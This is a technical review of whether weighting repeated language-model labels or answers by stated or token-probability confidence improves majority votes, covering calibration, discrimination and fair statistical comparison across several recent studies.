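The model's confidence rose when the prompt contained solved examples but otherwise hardly changed, even when accuracy did. When the prompt contained only the patient's data, confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. That run is a poor test because the model never correctly identified a case of kidney injury and seems to have answered "no" for everyone. With solved examples, the model made real predictions, but the AUROC was 0.533, still barely above chance.

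In the same run, the language model's average confidence stayed nearly constant while its accuracy varied. Dasula and colleagues divided the patients into three groups by how confident XGBoost was. The language model was right for 54%, 74% and 65% of the patients in these groups, and its average confidence was 0.934, 0.935 and 0.943, respectively.

The language model's errors were partly predictable. The researchers trained a second program to predict when the model would be right, mainly from how closely the model's stated reasons matched the features XGBoost relied on. The best version had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.08. A simpler version had a lower calibration error, 0.04, so it would look better on calibration alone, but its AUROC of 0.55 makes it nearly useless for weighting.

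### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests each kind of confidence against correct answers in larger models. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate request, chose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" to state its confidence. The first table gives AUROCs for models that answered without reasoning, on four-option factual questions (SimpleQA) and ten-option science and engineering questions (MMLU-Pro).

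| Model | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, token probability | MMLU-Pro, stated | MMLU-Pro, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

In every case, token probabilities ranked the answers better than asking the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The requested scores had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.68. The lowest AUROC came from Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where almost 99% of its scores were 100.

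At an AUROC of 0.60, confidence adds little information to a vote. Suppose that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels, and that a label with middling confidence is right 70% of the time. If its confidence is one standard deviation higher, this rises to 77%, and if it is one lower, this falls to 62%. With log-odds weights, a label can outvote two opposing ones if its confidence is one standard deviation above the middle and theirs is one below, but not if these distances are only half a standard deviation. At an AUROC of 0.80, half a standard deviation is enough.

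Models that reason before answering did somewhat better. The second table gives the AUROC of their stated confidence. It also adds two harder sets of questions, the expert-level multiple-choice set SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has no answer options.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B, with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
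| Kimi K2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

For two of these models Kumaran could also measure token-probability confidence, and stated confidence ranked the answers better in four of seven comparisons. The token probabilities were often already near 1 when he measured them, as with labels that follow a written argument. Stated confidence is therefore a more reasonable choice for reasoning models than the first table suggests. On HLE the models were badly overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.43 to 0.67, yet their AUROCs were close to their AUROCs on other questions. The strongest current models are newer than any of these and may do better.

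Kumaran then asked each model whether to show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o's numerical confidence on SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.84 for the decision and 0.61 for correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and confidence format, the difference averaged 0.16. For token probabilities in the models without reasoning, the difference was close to zero.

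This difference could appear even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the model's chance of being right. If the model withheld every answer whose estimate fell below some threshold, the estimate would predict withholding better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore checked how much each measure added to the others. In the models without reasoning, token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the measures together could explain about correctness, while the stated measures typically added about 2% each. The stated measures added far more when predicting whether the model would withhold its answer.

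He also removed from stated confidence the part that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. The correctness figure is probably too low, because when many answers have the same stated score, subtracting the predicted part ranks them by token probability in reverse. In an extreme case, Gemma 4's numerical scores on MMLU-Pro were nearly all 100, and the remainder had an AUROC of 0.215. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80, so reversing their ranking would give a similar figure, 0.20. The calculation of what each measure adds doesn't have this problem, so it better supports the conclusion that a researcher with token probabilities from such a model gains little by also asking for a number.

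### Why stated confidence is flat or inflated

One proposed cause is that a model's stated confidence comes largely from its tendency to keep an answer rather than withhold it. Kumaran examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. A simple classifier using this activity reached an AUROC of 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later withhold the answer, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was right. Altering the activity along a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers, which suggests that stated confidence and withholding share a cause.

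In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's preference for high confidence. They then identified the internal components responsible for the difference. A small group, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of it, and largely the same components appeared across three sets of questions. Further tests suggested that these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is right, which would explain confidence that is high by default.

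Training may cause this default. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on human preferences makes models more overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found higher calibration error after instruction tuning, which fits this. Kumaran suggests that such training may reward confidence that makes replies suitably cautious, without tying that confidence closely to correctness. None of the three followed a model through training to see when its confidence becomes inflated.

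### Correcting the scores

Changing a model's internal activity can greatly improve its calibration. Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of the ten most important components with a fixed average, which cut the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.57 to 0.02 on a set of factual questions. Subtracting a fixed pattern from the components' activity worked about as well for that model and cut the error of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.49 to 0.11. The improvements were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the best settings removed about a third of Qwen's error and just over half of Llama's.

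Both methods apply the same correction to every answer. They can lower an inflated average confidence to the model's true accuracy without ranking right answers any higher relative to wrong ones, so better calibration doesn't imply better discrimination. Rescaling the scores after the model has stated them can't change the AUROC if their order stays the same. If right and wrong labels get the same score, a correction can separate them only by adding new information about each item, as the program that compared Qwen's reasons with XGBoost's did.

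### Discrimination among the labels being combined

Weighting labels by confidence helps only if confidence tends to be higher for the right labels than for the wrong ones among those being combined. Suppose a model labels 100 forum posts for trouble at work and for hostile tone. It gets 95 of the work labels and 60 of the tone labels right, and it always states a confidence of 0.95 for work and 0.60 for tone. Over all 200 labels, the AUROC is 0.75, higher than for nearly all the stated confidences that Kumaran measured. Among the tone labels alone it is 0.5, so weighting votes on a post's tone by confidence would change nothing. Weighting could help a score that combines a post's work and tone labels, because the work label is more reliable and has the higher confidence.

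The survey ratings may have a similar limitation. If high confidence mainly means that a comment is clear, repeated predictions for the same comment will tend to have the same confidence, so weighting them by confidence will hardly change their average. Predictions for clear comments also tend to agree. Across the four combinations of prompt and model that Hong and colleagues tested, predictions differed by at most one point for 93.5% of comments.

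Confidence may depend on the question and hardly at all on the answer, which is the most worrying possibility for a vote on one question. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Seo, Lim and Kim showing that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer given. A model would then be about as confident when it labels a post "hostile" as when it labels the same post "not hostile". AUROC over the whole dataset could still be high, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, so Taubenfeld and colleagues measure discrimination within each question.

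## How can the gain from weighting be measured fairly across models?

The simplest fair test is to combine the same labels with and without confidence weights and compare both results with the right answers. A researcher who has stored the labels and confidences can do this without querying a model again. For a numerical score, the researcher compares the two errors on each item. A total gives only one figure per dataset, so the researcher resamples the items at random many times and compares the two errors each time.

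### Comparisons that change more than the weights

In the gpt-4.1-nano study by Zhang and colleagues, each vote used labels from a different prompt, so even the comparison between confidence phrases and numbers mixes the effect of the weights with that of the prompt. Counting each set of labels again with equal weights would have separated the two effects.

Training a model to give better confidence can also change its labels. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained one small model in several ways and counted each version's votes with and without weighting them by confidence, breaking ties at random. Their own method, listed first in the table, rewards the model for being more confident at promising points in its reasoning than at unpromising ones. The second rewards only right answers, and the third also penalises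 stated confidence that doesn't match correctness.

| Training method | Unweighted vote | Weighted vote | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | 73.3% | 74.8% | +1.5 |
| GRPO | 71.9% | 72.3% | +0.4 |
| RLCR | 68.3% | 67.5% | −0.8 |

If we compared RLCM's weighted vote with GRPO's unweighted vote, the gain would be 2.9 points, but almost half of that comes from better labels. Only the differences within each row measure the effect of the weights.

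Some methods use confidence together with other information. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) divides 128 answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, but a group whose answers disagree passes part of its vote to groups with similar written reasoning. In one example, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. Confidence weights alone would have kept the wrong answer ahead, by 2.87 to 1.96, but passing votes between groups reversed the result. The method's gain over a majority vote therefore doesn't measure the effect of confidence weighting alone.

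Dropping the least confident labels is a form of weighting, because it gives them a weight of zero. Researchers should still report its effect separately from the effect of weighting the remaining labels, as *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) does.

Tuning the weights on the test questions can produce an apparent gain even when weighting doesn't help. Suppose confidence is useless and a researcher tries seven settings, each of which changes 50 of 1,000 decisions at random, with each change equally likely to improve or worsen the decision. If the settings were independent, the best of the seven would show an average gain of about one percentage point. Real settings overlap, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) mixed two kinds of weight and chose the proportions from seven options, separately for each model and benchmark, to maximise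 accuracy on the test questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their temperature on a separate 10% of the questions.

Asking for confidence uses tokens that could produce more labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that it takes 1.7 times as many tokens on short classification tasks, so ten labels with stated confidence use as many tokens as 17 without it. A fair test therefore compares a weighted vote over ten labels with an unweighted vote over 17. The extra labels may not add much accuracy. In *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), going from 9 votes to 17 raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 points on SuperGPQA and changed it by between −0.22 and 3.33 points on other sets of questions.

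The fair number of extra labels also depends on which tokens count. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares voting with a method that checks an answer's steps. The checking method used as many tokens as about 8 plain answers when only generated tokens counted, and about 19 when the tokens the model read were included.

### Controls

Shuffling the confidences tests whether the gain depends on matching each confidence to its own label. The researcher shuffles the confidences among the repeated labels of each post, recounts the weighted vote, and repeats this many times. This keeps the spread of the weights but removes any connection with correctness. Shuffled weights will usually do slightly worse than equal ones, because they sometimes overturn a correct majority by chance. Real confidences should therefore have to beat the unweighted vote as well as the shuffled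 one.

A shuffle tests different things depending on which values the researcher exchanges. Kook and colleagues weight an answer by how much of its wording appears in the documents the model retrieved. The average score was 0.080 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this difference stayed the same when they exchanged documents between answers to the same question. Exchanging documents between questions reduced the difference to 0.025, and using random words instead reduced it to 0.002. The score therefore depends on finding documents that suit the question, and hardly at all on which attempt found them.

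When several models label each item, confidence may help only by identifying the better model. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95, while another is right 70% of the time and always gives 0.75. Weighting by confidence picks the first model's label in every disagreement, but so would weighting each model by its overall accuracy. A fair test therefore compares confidence weighting with weighting by each model's accuracy on other items. Confidence in individual labels is useful if confidence weighting does better. Shuffling each model's confidences among its own labels for different items is a similar check, because it preserves the model's average confidence.

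A model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to the value of its vote. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) adds the vote of a second model, the verifier, to repeated answers from a first. One verifier did harm despite having the same overall accuracy as its control, because its accuracy fell from 87% overall to 36% on the questions where its vote decided the result. The paper also warns against comparing a more accurate verifier with an extra answer from the first model, since any gain could come from the verifier's greater accuracy rather than from its being a different model.

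The treatment of ties can also produce a gain. Weighted votes rarely tie, so counting every tied unweighted vote as wrong, as Sakai and colleagues do, favors weighting. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unweighted votes are tied between a right and a wrong label. Breaking the ties at random would get about ten of them right, so counting them all as wrong adds about one percentage point to the apparent gain from weighting. Shuffling the confidences would reveal the problem, because much the same gain would remain.

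Confidence may also be useful mainly for breaking ties. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this by using it only when the unweighted vote was tied. With five answers per question, this gave an improvement of 1.3%, compared with 1.6% for full weighting. With ten answers, the improvements were 0.7% and 1.1%.

Finally, an upper bound on the gain from any weighting comes from counting an item as right whenever at least one of its labels is right. For yes-or-no attributes this bound is very loose, because whenever labels disagree, one of them must be right. Even random guessing would approach 100% by this measure if each item had enough labels.

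### A gain of one point on 1,000 items

Suppose a model labels the tone of 1,000 forum posts five times each. On 850 posts all five labels agree, so positive weights cannot change the result. Weighting changes the decision on 50 of the other 150 posts. It corrects 30 decisions and makes 20 wrong, so accuracy rises by one percentage point.

The exact form of McNemar's test assumes that weighting has no real effect, so each of the 50 changes is equally likely to help or to harm. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20% of the time, so *p* is about 0.20. The evidence for a gain is weak because the two votes differ in correctness on only 50 of the 1,000 items. The other items don't affect *p*, so the same 30 to 20 split would give the same *p* on 100,000 items.

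To calculate an interval, the researcher gives each item a difference of 1 if weighting corrected it, −1 if weighting spoiled it, and 0 otherwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends basing the standard error on such differences when two systems answer the same questions:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here *dᵢ* is the difference on item *i*, and *d̄* is the average difference. The standard error is 0.71 points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points. If the unweighted vote is right on 89% of the posts and the weighted vote on 90%, treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of posts would give an interval from −1.7 to 3.7 points, almost twice as wide.

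If 60% of changed decisions are improvements, an experiment needs about 190 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If weighting changes 50 decisions per 1,000 posts, the experiment needs nearly 4,000 posts.

McNemar's test works only for results that are right or wrong. For numerical scores, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes a test that randomly reverses the signs of the items' score differences many times. It then counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The same test suits experiments that redraw the labels and record how often each vote is right. Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, drew 500 sets of answers for each question from a stored pool of 30. Redrawing makes the result for each question more precise but doesn't increase the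 number of questions in the sample.

### One result under several measures

Suppose 800 of the 850 unanimous labels are right, and that the unweighted vote is right on 90 of the 150 contested posts and the weighted vote on 100. Accuracy over all 1,000 posts is then 89% without weighting and 90% with it. The upper bound for any weighting is 95%, because each contested post has at least one right label. Suppose also that an unweighted vote would need nine labels per post, instead of five, to reach 90%.

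| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, all posts | 90 − 89 | 1.0 |
| Percentage points, contested posts | 66.7 − 60 | 6.7 |
| Relative improvement in accuracy | 90/89 − 1 | 1.1% |
| Reduction in errors | 10/110 | 9.1% |
| Share of the gap to the upper bound | (90 − 89)/(95 − 89) | 16.7% |
| Labels saved at equal accuracy | 1 − 5/9 | 44% |

All six figures are correct, and *p* is still 0.20. Percentage points over all items show most clearly what a user would gain. The figure for contested items shows how well the weights work where they can matter, but a reader also needs to know how many items are contested.

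Sakai and colleagues report their result in several of these ways. Their method raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2% on 12,032 questions, a gain of 1.5 points. On the 8,099 questions where no answer won at least 12 of the 16 groups, the gain was 2.24 points, or 38% of the gap to the upper bound. On these questions, the method corrected 366 of the majority's errors and made 185 of its right answers wrong (*p* around 10⁻¹⁴). Another version corrected 187 errors and made 39 right answers wrong. When it disagreed with the majority, it was right more often than the first version, but it gained less overall because it disagreed less often.

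The same gain in percentage points looks larger for a weak model than for a strong one when it is reported as relative improvement. A rise in accuracy from 30% to 33% is a relative improvement of 10%, while a rise from 90% to 93% is only 3.3%. Yet the second rise removes 30% of the errors, and the first removes about 4%. Taubenfeld and colleagues report relative improvement, so their figures are slightly larger than the gains in percentage points.

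The number of labels saved tends to be the most impressive figure, because extra votes soon stop adding much. If going from 9 labels to 17 adds half a point, a weighted vote that gains half a point with 9 labels saves 8 of 17 labels, or 47%. For their best kind of confidence, Taubenfeld and colleagues report a saving of 46% and a relative improvement of 1.1%. When 30 unweighted answers didn't match the weighted vote, they counted the unweighted vote as needing 31. The measured saving for a weighted vote over ten answers is therefore at most 68%, even if no number of unweighted answers could match it.

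### Averages over models

Kook and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions that require searching through documents. Each model answered every question eight times and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when votes are weighted by these scores.

| Benchmark | Tongyi-DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Average |
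|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | +6.0 | +3.4 | −1.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| GAIA | −5.8 | +1.9 | +3.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| BrowseComp | +1.3 | +5.3 | +7.3 | +7.6 | +6.3 | +5.6 |
| FRAMES | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −4.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The average gain over all 20 combinations is 1.8 points, and every model gains on average. But weighting helped in only 12 combinations, made no difference in two and lowered accuracy in six, and four of the five models lost accuracy on at least one benchmark. Most of the average gain comes from BrowseComp, and it falls to 0.5 points when that benchmark is excluded.

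The average gain also depends on whether each question or each combination of model and benchmark counts equally. Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus had 830 questions, while the other combinations had at most 150 each. Averaging over questions would give this one combination, which had a gain of 6 points, more than a fifth of the total weight. Averaging over combinations is better for judging how weighting performs across models and tasks, provided the separate results appear alongside the average.

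Some of these differences are tiny, such as 0.7 points on 150 questions, which is a net change of one question. The 5.8-point loss on GAIA is a net loss of six questions out of 103. If weighting changed only those six results, an exact test gives *p* = 0.03, but if it made eight correct answers wrong and corrected two others, *p* is 0.11. Reports should therefore give the number of decisions that improved and worsened for each model, along with a paired confidence interval.

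A consistent gain across models is weaker evidence if they all answered the same questions, because a question with a tempting wrong answer may make weighting fail for several models at once. For an overall confidence interval, Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 rows, one for each combination of nine models and roughly 17,000 questions, and resampled the rows as if they were independent. If the nine models' gains on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is 1.6 times the estimate that assumes independence. If the correlation is 1, it is three times that estimate. The correlation between the models' gains may be much lower than the correlation between their accuracies.

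A researcher can resample whole questions, keeping all the models' results for each question together, to get an interval for the average gain of these nine models on similar questions. The interval doesn't show how much the gain would vary with a new model. Nine models from three families are a small sample for estimating that, however many questions they answer.

Testing each model separately also raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive even if weighting never has any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of tests, and three did afterwards. Before claiming that weighting helps some models but not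 others, a researcher needs to make a similar correction. The researcher also needs to test directly whether the gains differ, because the same underlying effect can easily produce a significant gain for one model and an insignificant one for another.

Strong models should gain fewer percentage points from weighting, even when their confidence is equally good, because they leave fewer errors to correct. In the experiments by Kook and colleagues, the gap between the unweighted vote and the upper bound was 11 to 21 points on BrowseComp but only 5 to 9 points on FRAMES, where weighting didn't help on average. The gain is also limited when a model's labels rarely disagree, because weighting then changes few decisions. If it changes 10 decisions in 1,000, improving six and worsening four, the gain is 0.2 points, whereas 50 changes in the same proportions would give a gain of one point.

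## Does weighting help when one model labels the same item several times?

Weighting votes by confidence usually raises a single model's average accuracy by less than two percentage points over an unweighted vote on the same answers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, exam and search questions, each with one checkable correct answer. The only classification experiment showed a larger gain, of up to 5.2 points, but its weighted and unweighted votes used different labels.

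### Nine models on reasoning questions

In the largest study, Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), exam questions with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro) and a mix of reasoning puzzles (Big-Bench Hard). Each model answered every question 30 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.

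The researchers measured confidence in four ways. The first, response probability, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the whole reply, including the reasoning, which avoids penalising long replies. For the other three, they added a short prompt after the finished answer. One prompt asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and another asked for either 0 or 1. The fourth measure, P(True), used the 0-or-1 prompt but took the probability the model gave to "1" instead of the digit it wrote.

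To turn the confidences into weights, they divided each by a temperature *T*, took the exponential, and scaled the results to add up to one:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

The answer with the largest total weight wins. The temperature matters because a model's P(True) values for one question are often close together. If the confidences are used directly as weights, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 gets only 1.06 times the weight of an answer with 0.90. A temperature of 0.05 raises that ratio to 2.7.

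| Confidence measure | Gain with 5 answers | Gain with 10 answers | Answers saved, with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Response probability | 1.1% | 0.8% | 31% |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 46% |

The gains are relative, so the 1.1% for P(True) would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%, and the 0.4% for a stated score would raise it to 70.3%. An unweighted vote needed 18.6 answers on average to match ten answers weighted by P(True).

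These small gains are unlikely to be due to chance. When Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled all questions and models, the gain from P(True) with ten answers was 1.03%, with a 95% interval from 0.96% to 1.10%. The models answered the same questions, which could make this interval too narrow, but even tripling its width would give a range of only about 0.8% to 1.2%. For the score from 0 to 100, the tripled interval would be about 0.3% to 0.6%.

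All nine models date from 2024, and stronger models make fewer errors for weighting to correct. The gain from P(True) varied with the questions, from 0.6% on GSM8K to 2.0% on MATH. Users of most leading commercial models can't get P(True) and would have to rely on stated scores, which helped less.

### Discrimination within one question

To explain why some measures worked better than others, Taubenfeld and colleagues defined within-question discrimination. They took every pair of answers to the same question in which one was right and the other wrong, and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence:

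$$\text{WQD}=\frac{\sum_q \text{pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence}}{\sum_q R_q W_q}$$

Here *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers to question *q*. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, one with 29 right and one wrong contributes 29, and a unanimous question contributes none. The measure therefore depends mostly on questions where the vote is close. The formula gives no credit for ties. The 0-or-1 score must tie on most pairs, yet it reached 52.2%, so the reported figures presumably count a tie as half.

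| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The 0-or-1 score was the best calibrated but the least useful for voting. Calibration error was measured after rescaling each model's scores to fit its accuracy. If a model writes "1" after almost every answer, rescaling can turn that "1" into the model's average accuracy, which is almost perfectly calibrated but barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

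However, good calibration doesn't make a measure worse for voting. P(True) was the second-best calibrated and the most useful for voting, while response probability was the worst calibrated and the second most useful. The four measures ranked in the same order by within-question discrimination as by savings. This fits the theory, although two rankings of four measures would match by chance one time in 24.

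Larger models weren't consistently better at this. In each of the three families, the middle-sized model had the highest average discrimination for P(True). Individual scores ranged from 53.5%, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Big-Bench Hard, to 81.4%, for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K.

### How strong the weights should be

With discrimination this modest, confidence shouldn't easily override the number of votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried ignoring the count and picking the answer with the highest P(True). This lowered accuracy by 1.9% with five answers and 4.5% with ten, compared with an unweighted vote. Picking the most confident of ten answers was only about as good as an unweighted vote over five. Extra answers help a vote, but they also make it more likely that a wrong answer will receive an unusually high confidence.

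A badly chosen temperature has much the same effect. With stated scores from 0 to 100 and a temperature of 1, a ten-point difference multiplies the weight by about 22,000. That setting lowered accuracy by 1.4% with ten answers and by 2.6% with thirty. Using the stated scores directly as weights raised accuracy by 0.4% with ten answers, the same gain as tuning the temperature. The raw scores are therefore safer for a researcher who has no checked answers with which to tune the temperature.

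The 0.8-point loss that Wang and colleagues found for RLCR may have a similar cause. Weighting improved results for their other two training methods, RLCM and GRPO. RLCR trains the model to state its confidence as a number, whereas the other two used a probe, a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. RLCM's probe was trained alongside the model, and GRPO's was trained afterwards on answers to 80 problems. The three results may therefore differ because of the source of the confidence as well as the training.

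Wang and colleagues attribute RLCR's loss to its coarse scores. In the distribution they show, half the scores are 0.01 or lower, with a smaller cluster around 0.5. If these scores were used as weights, one wrong answer at 0.5 would outweigh 49 right answers at 0.01.

The votes may not have used scores like these. On the paper's five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR's accuracy averaged 61.0% and its calibration error averaged 0.189. All of that error came from overconfidence, so its average confidence must have been about 0.80. If most of the scores in the votes were high, the weights would have been nearly equal, and the 0.8-point loss might be chance. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem in either can change the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

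Stronger weighting worked better when there were far more answers. *Deep Think with Confidence* combined 512 answers per question from reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Its confidence measure uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on one of them. The table shows accuracy averaged over 23 combinations of model and question set, with confidence measured over different parts of the reasoning. An unweighted vote scored 83.0%.

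| Part of the reasoning | All answers, weighted | Most confident 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| First 10% | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| Last 10% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens | 83.0% | 84.4% |

Weighting alone added at most 0.2 points. With 512 answers, random variation in the vote is small, so weights change the result only if they differ enough to overcome the majority's real lead. Discarding the least confident 90% of answers, a much stronger form of weighting, added up to 1.6 points. The end of the reasoning was more informative than the beginning, where the model mostly restates the problem and plans its approach.

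The average combines large gains and large losses. On one 30-problem competition, keeping only the most confident 10% of answers, with confidence measured over all of the reasoning, raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 80.3%. Keeping the top 90% was safer but gained at most 0.4 points on average.

Few labelling projects could use this method, because it needs many answers per item. The most confident ten per cent of 512 answers is about 51, enough for another vote. With only ten labels, it is a single label, so the method becomes picking the most confident label, which did harm in the experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

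### Attempts that find different evidence

Weighting by stated confidence worked better with search agents, which are models that look up documents before answering. In experiments by Kook and colleagues, weighting eight attempts this way raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average. They asked for the confidence score in a separate request after each answer, with the search tools switched off.

Search attempts at the same question can find different documents, which may give the model better grounds for varying its confidence than it has when it repeatedly labels a forum post from the same text. In one of the settings, correct attempts had retrieved 94% of the documents known to support the answer, and incorrect attempts 31%, though some of that difference arises because some questions are harder than others.

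For these agents, weighting by the token-probability measure from *Deep Think with Confidence* raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, about half the gain from stated scores. But it lowered accuracy in only two combinations, compared with six for stated scores.

Kook and colleagues attribute the weaker result to copying. The model gives high probabilities to words it repeats from a document in its input, whether or not they answer the question. In their main setting, the typical attempt took 93% of its content words from the retrieved documents. On the questions with the most copying, differences between attempts at the same question accounted for only 20% of the variation in token confidence, compared with 39% on the questions with the least. Asking a model to quote evidence from a post when labelling it could raise token probabilities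 in the same way.

The best weight in this study was the share of an answer's wording that appeared in a retrieved document, which isn't a measure of confidence. It improved on the unweighted vote in all 20 combinations, by 3.3 points on average. The difference was largest when only one or two of the eight attempts were right. On 122 such questions, this weight picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 49% for token confidence.

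### Agreement within groups, and fixed weights

Confidence measured by agreement among labels can't change the result of a vote on those same labels. Sakai and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring agreement separately within each of their 16 groups of eight answers. A group has high confidence if all eight answers match and low confidence if they are spread over many options. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on MMLU-Pro, sampling its answers with a lot of randomness.

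Across all groups and questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.70. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, even though it was the best measure for Taubenfeld and colleagues. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a small model sampled with so much randomness produces confident-sounding wrong answers and then gives them a high P(True). Averaging P(True) over all eight answers in a group gave an AUROC of 0.61, so how the researchers measured P(True) also mattered.

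Their method of passing votes between groups gained 1.5 points over an unweighted vote, but the comparison favours it. The unweighted vote counted one vote per group and ignored how close the vote within each group was. Suppose nine groups choose A over B by five to three, and seven groups choose B unanimously. A wins by nine groups to seven, even though B has 83 of the 128 answers. Weighting the groups by their agreement recovers some of this information, and a plain vote over all 128 answers would recover all of it. The main results don't include that plain vote, so part of the 1.5-point gain may not come from using confidence.

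The researchers tried to improve the method without using known answers by testing 25 combinations of confidence and quality scores for deciding which groups should receive passed votes. None did better than using the similarity of the groups' reasoning alone, and 11 did significantly worse.

Agreement is also a poor guide when a model is consistently wrong. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one, but the groups with the wrong answer agreed more closely, so the weighted result was wrong. Giving more weight to groups that disagreed would have produced the right answer there, but it did worse overall. Sakai and colleagues therefore ran a pilot with 100 questions in which they tried to choose between two versions of the method for each question. Choosing the version with the clearer winner got three more questions right than the unweighted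 vote, no more than the best single version did. Using the weighted answer only when both versions agreed, and the unweighted vote otherwise, got two more right. Choosing the better version every time would have gotten six more right.

Fixed weights, such as extra weight for the third label of every post, add even less when the labels come from one model and one prompt, because the labels differ in accuracy only by chance. In the data from Sakai and colleagues, the best of the 16 groups, chosen with hindsight, was right on 35.8% of questions, and the average was 35.4%. With ten options, the log-odds weights for those two accuracies differ by about 1%. Overturning a vote of nine to seven takes a difference of 29%, so weights like these could only break ties.

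### Repeated classification labels

Zhang and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that used classification tasks. They sampled 16 outputs from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for each item in the eight tasks from their main experiments.

| Vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unweighted, no confidence requested | 73.1% |
| Weighted by three confidence phrases | 75.3% |
| Weighted by a score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

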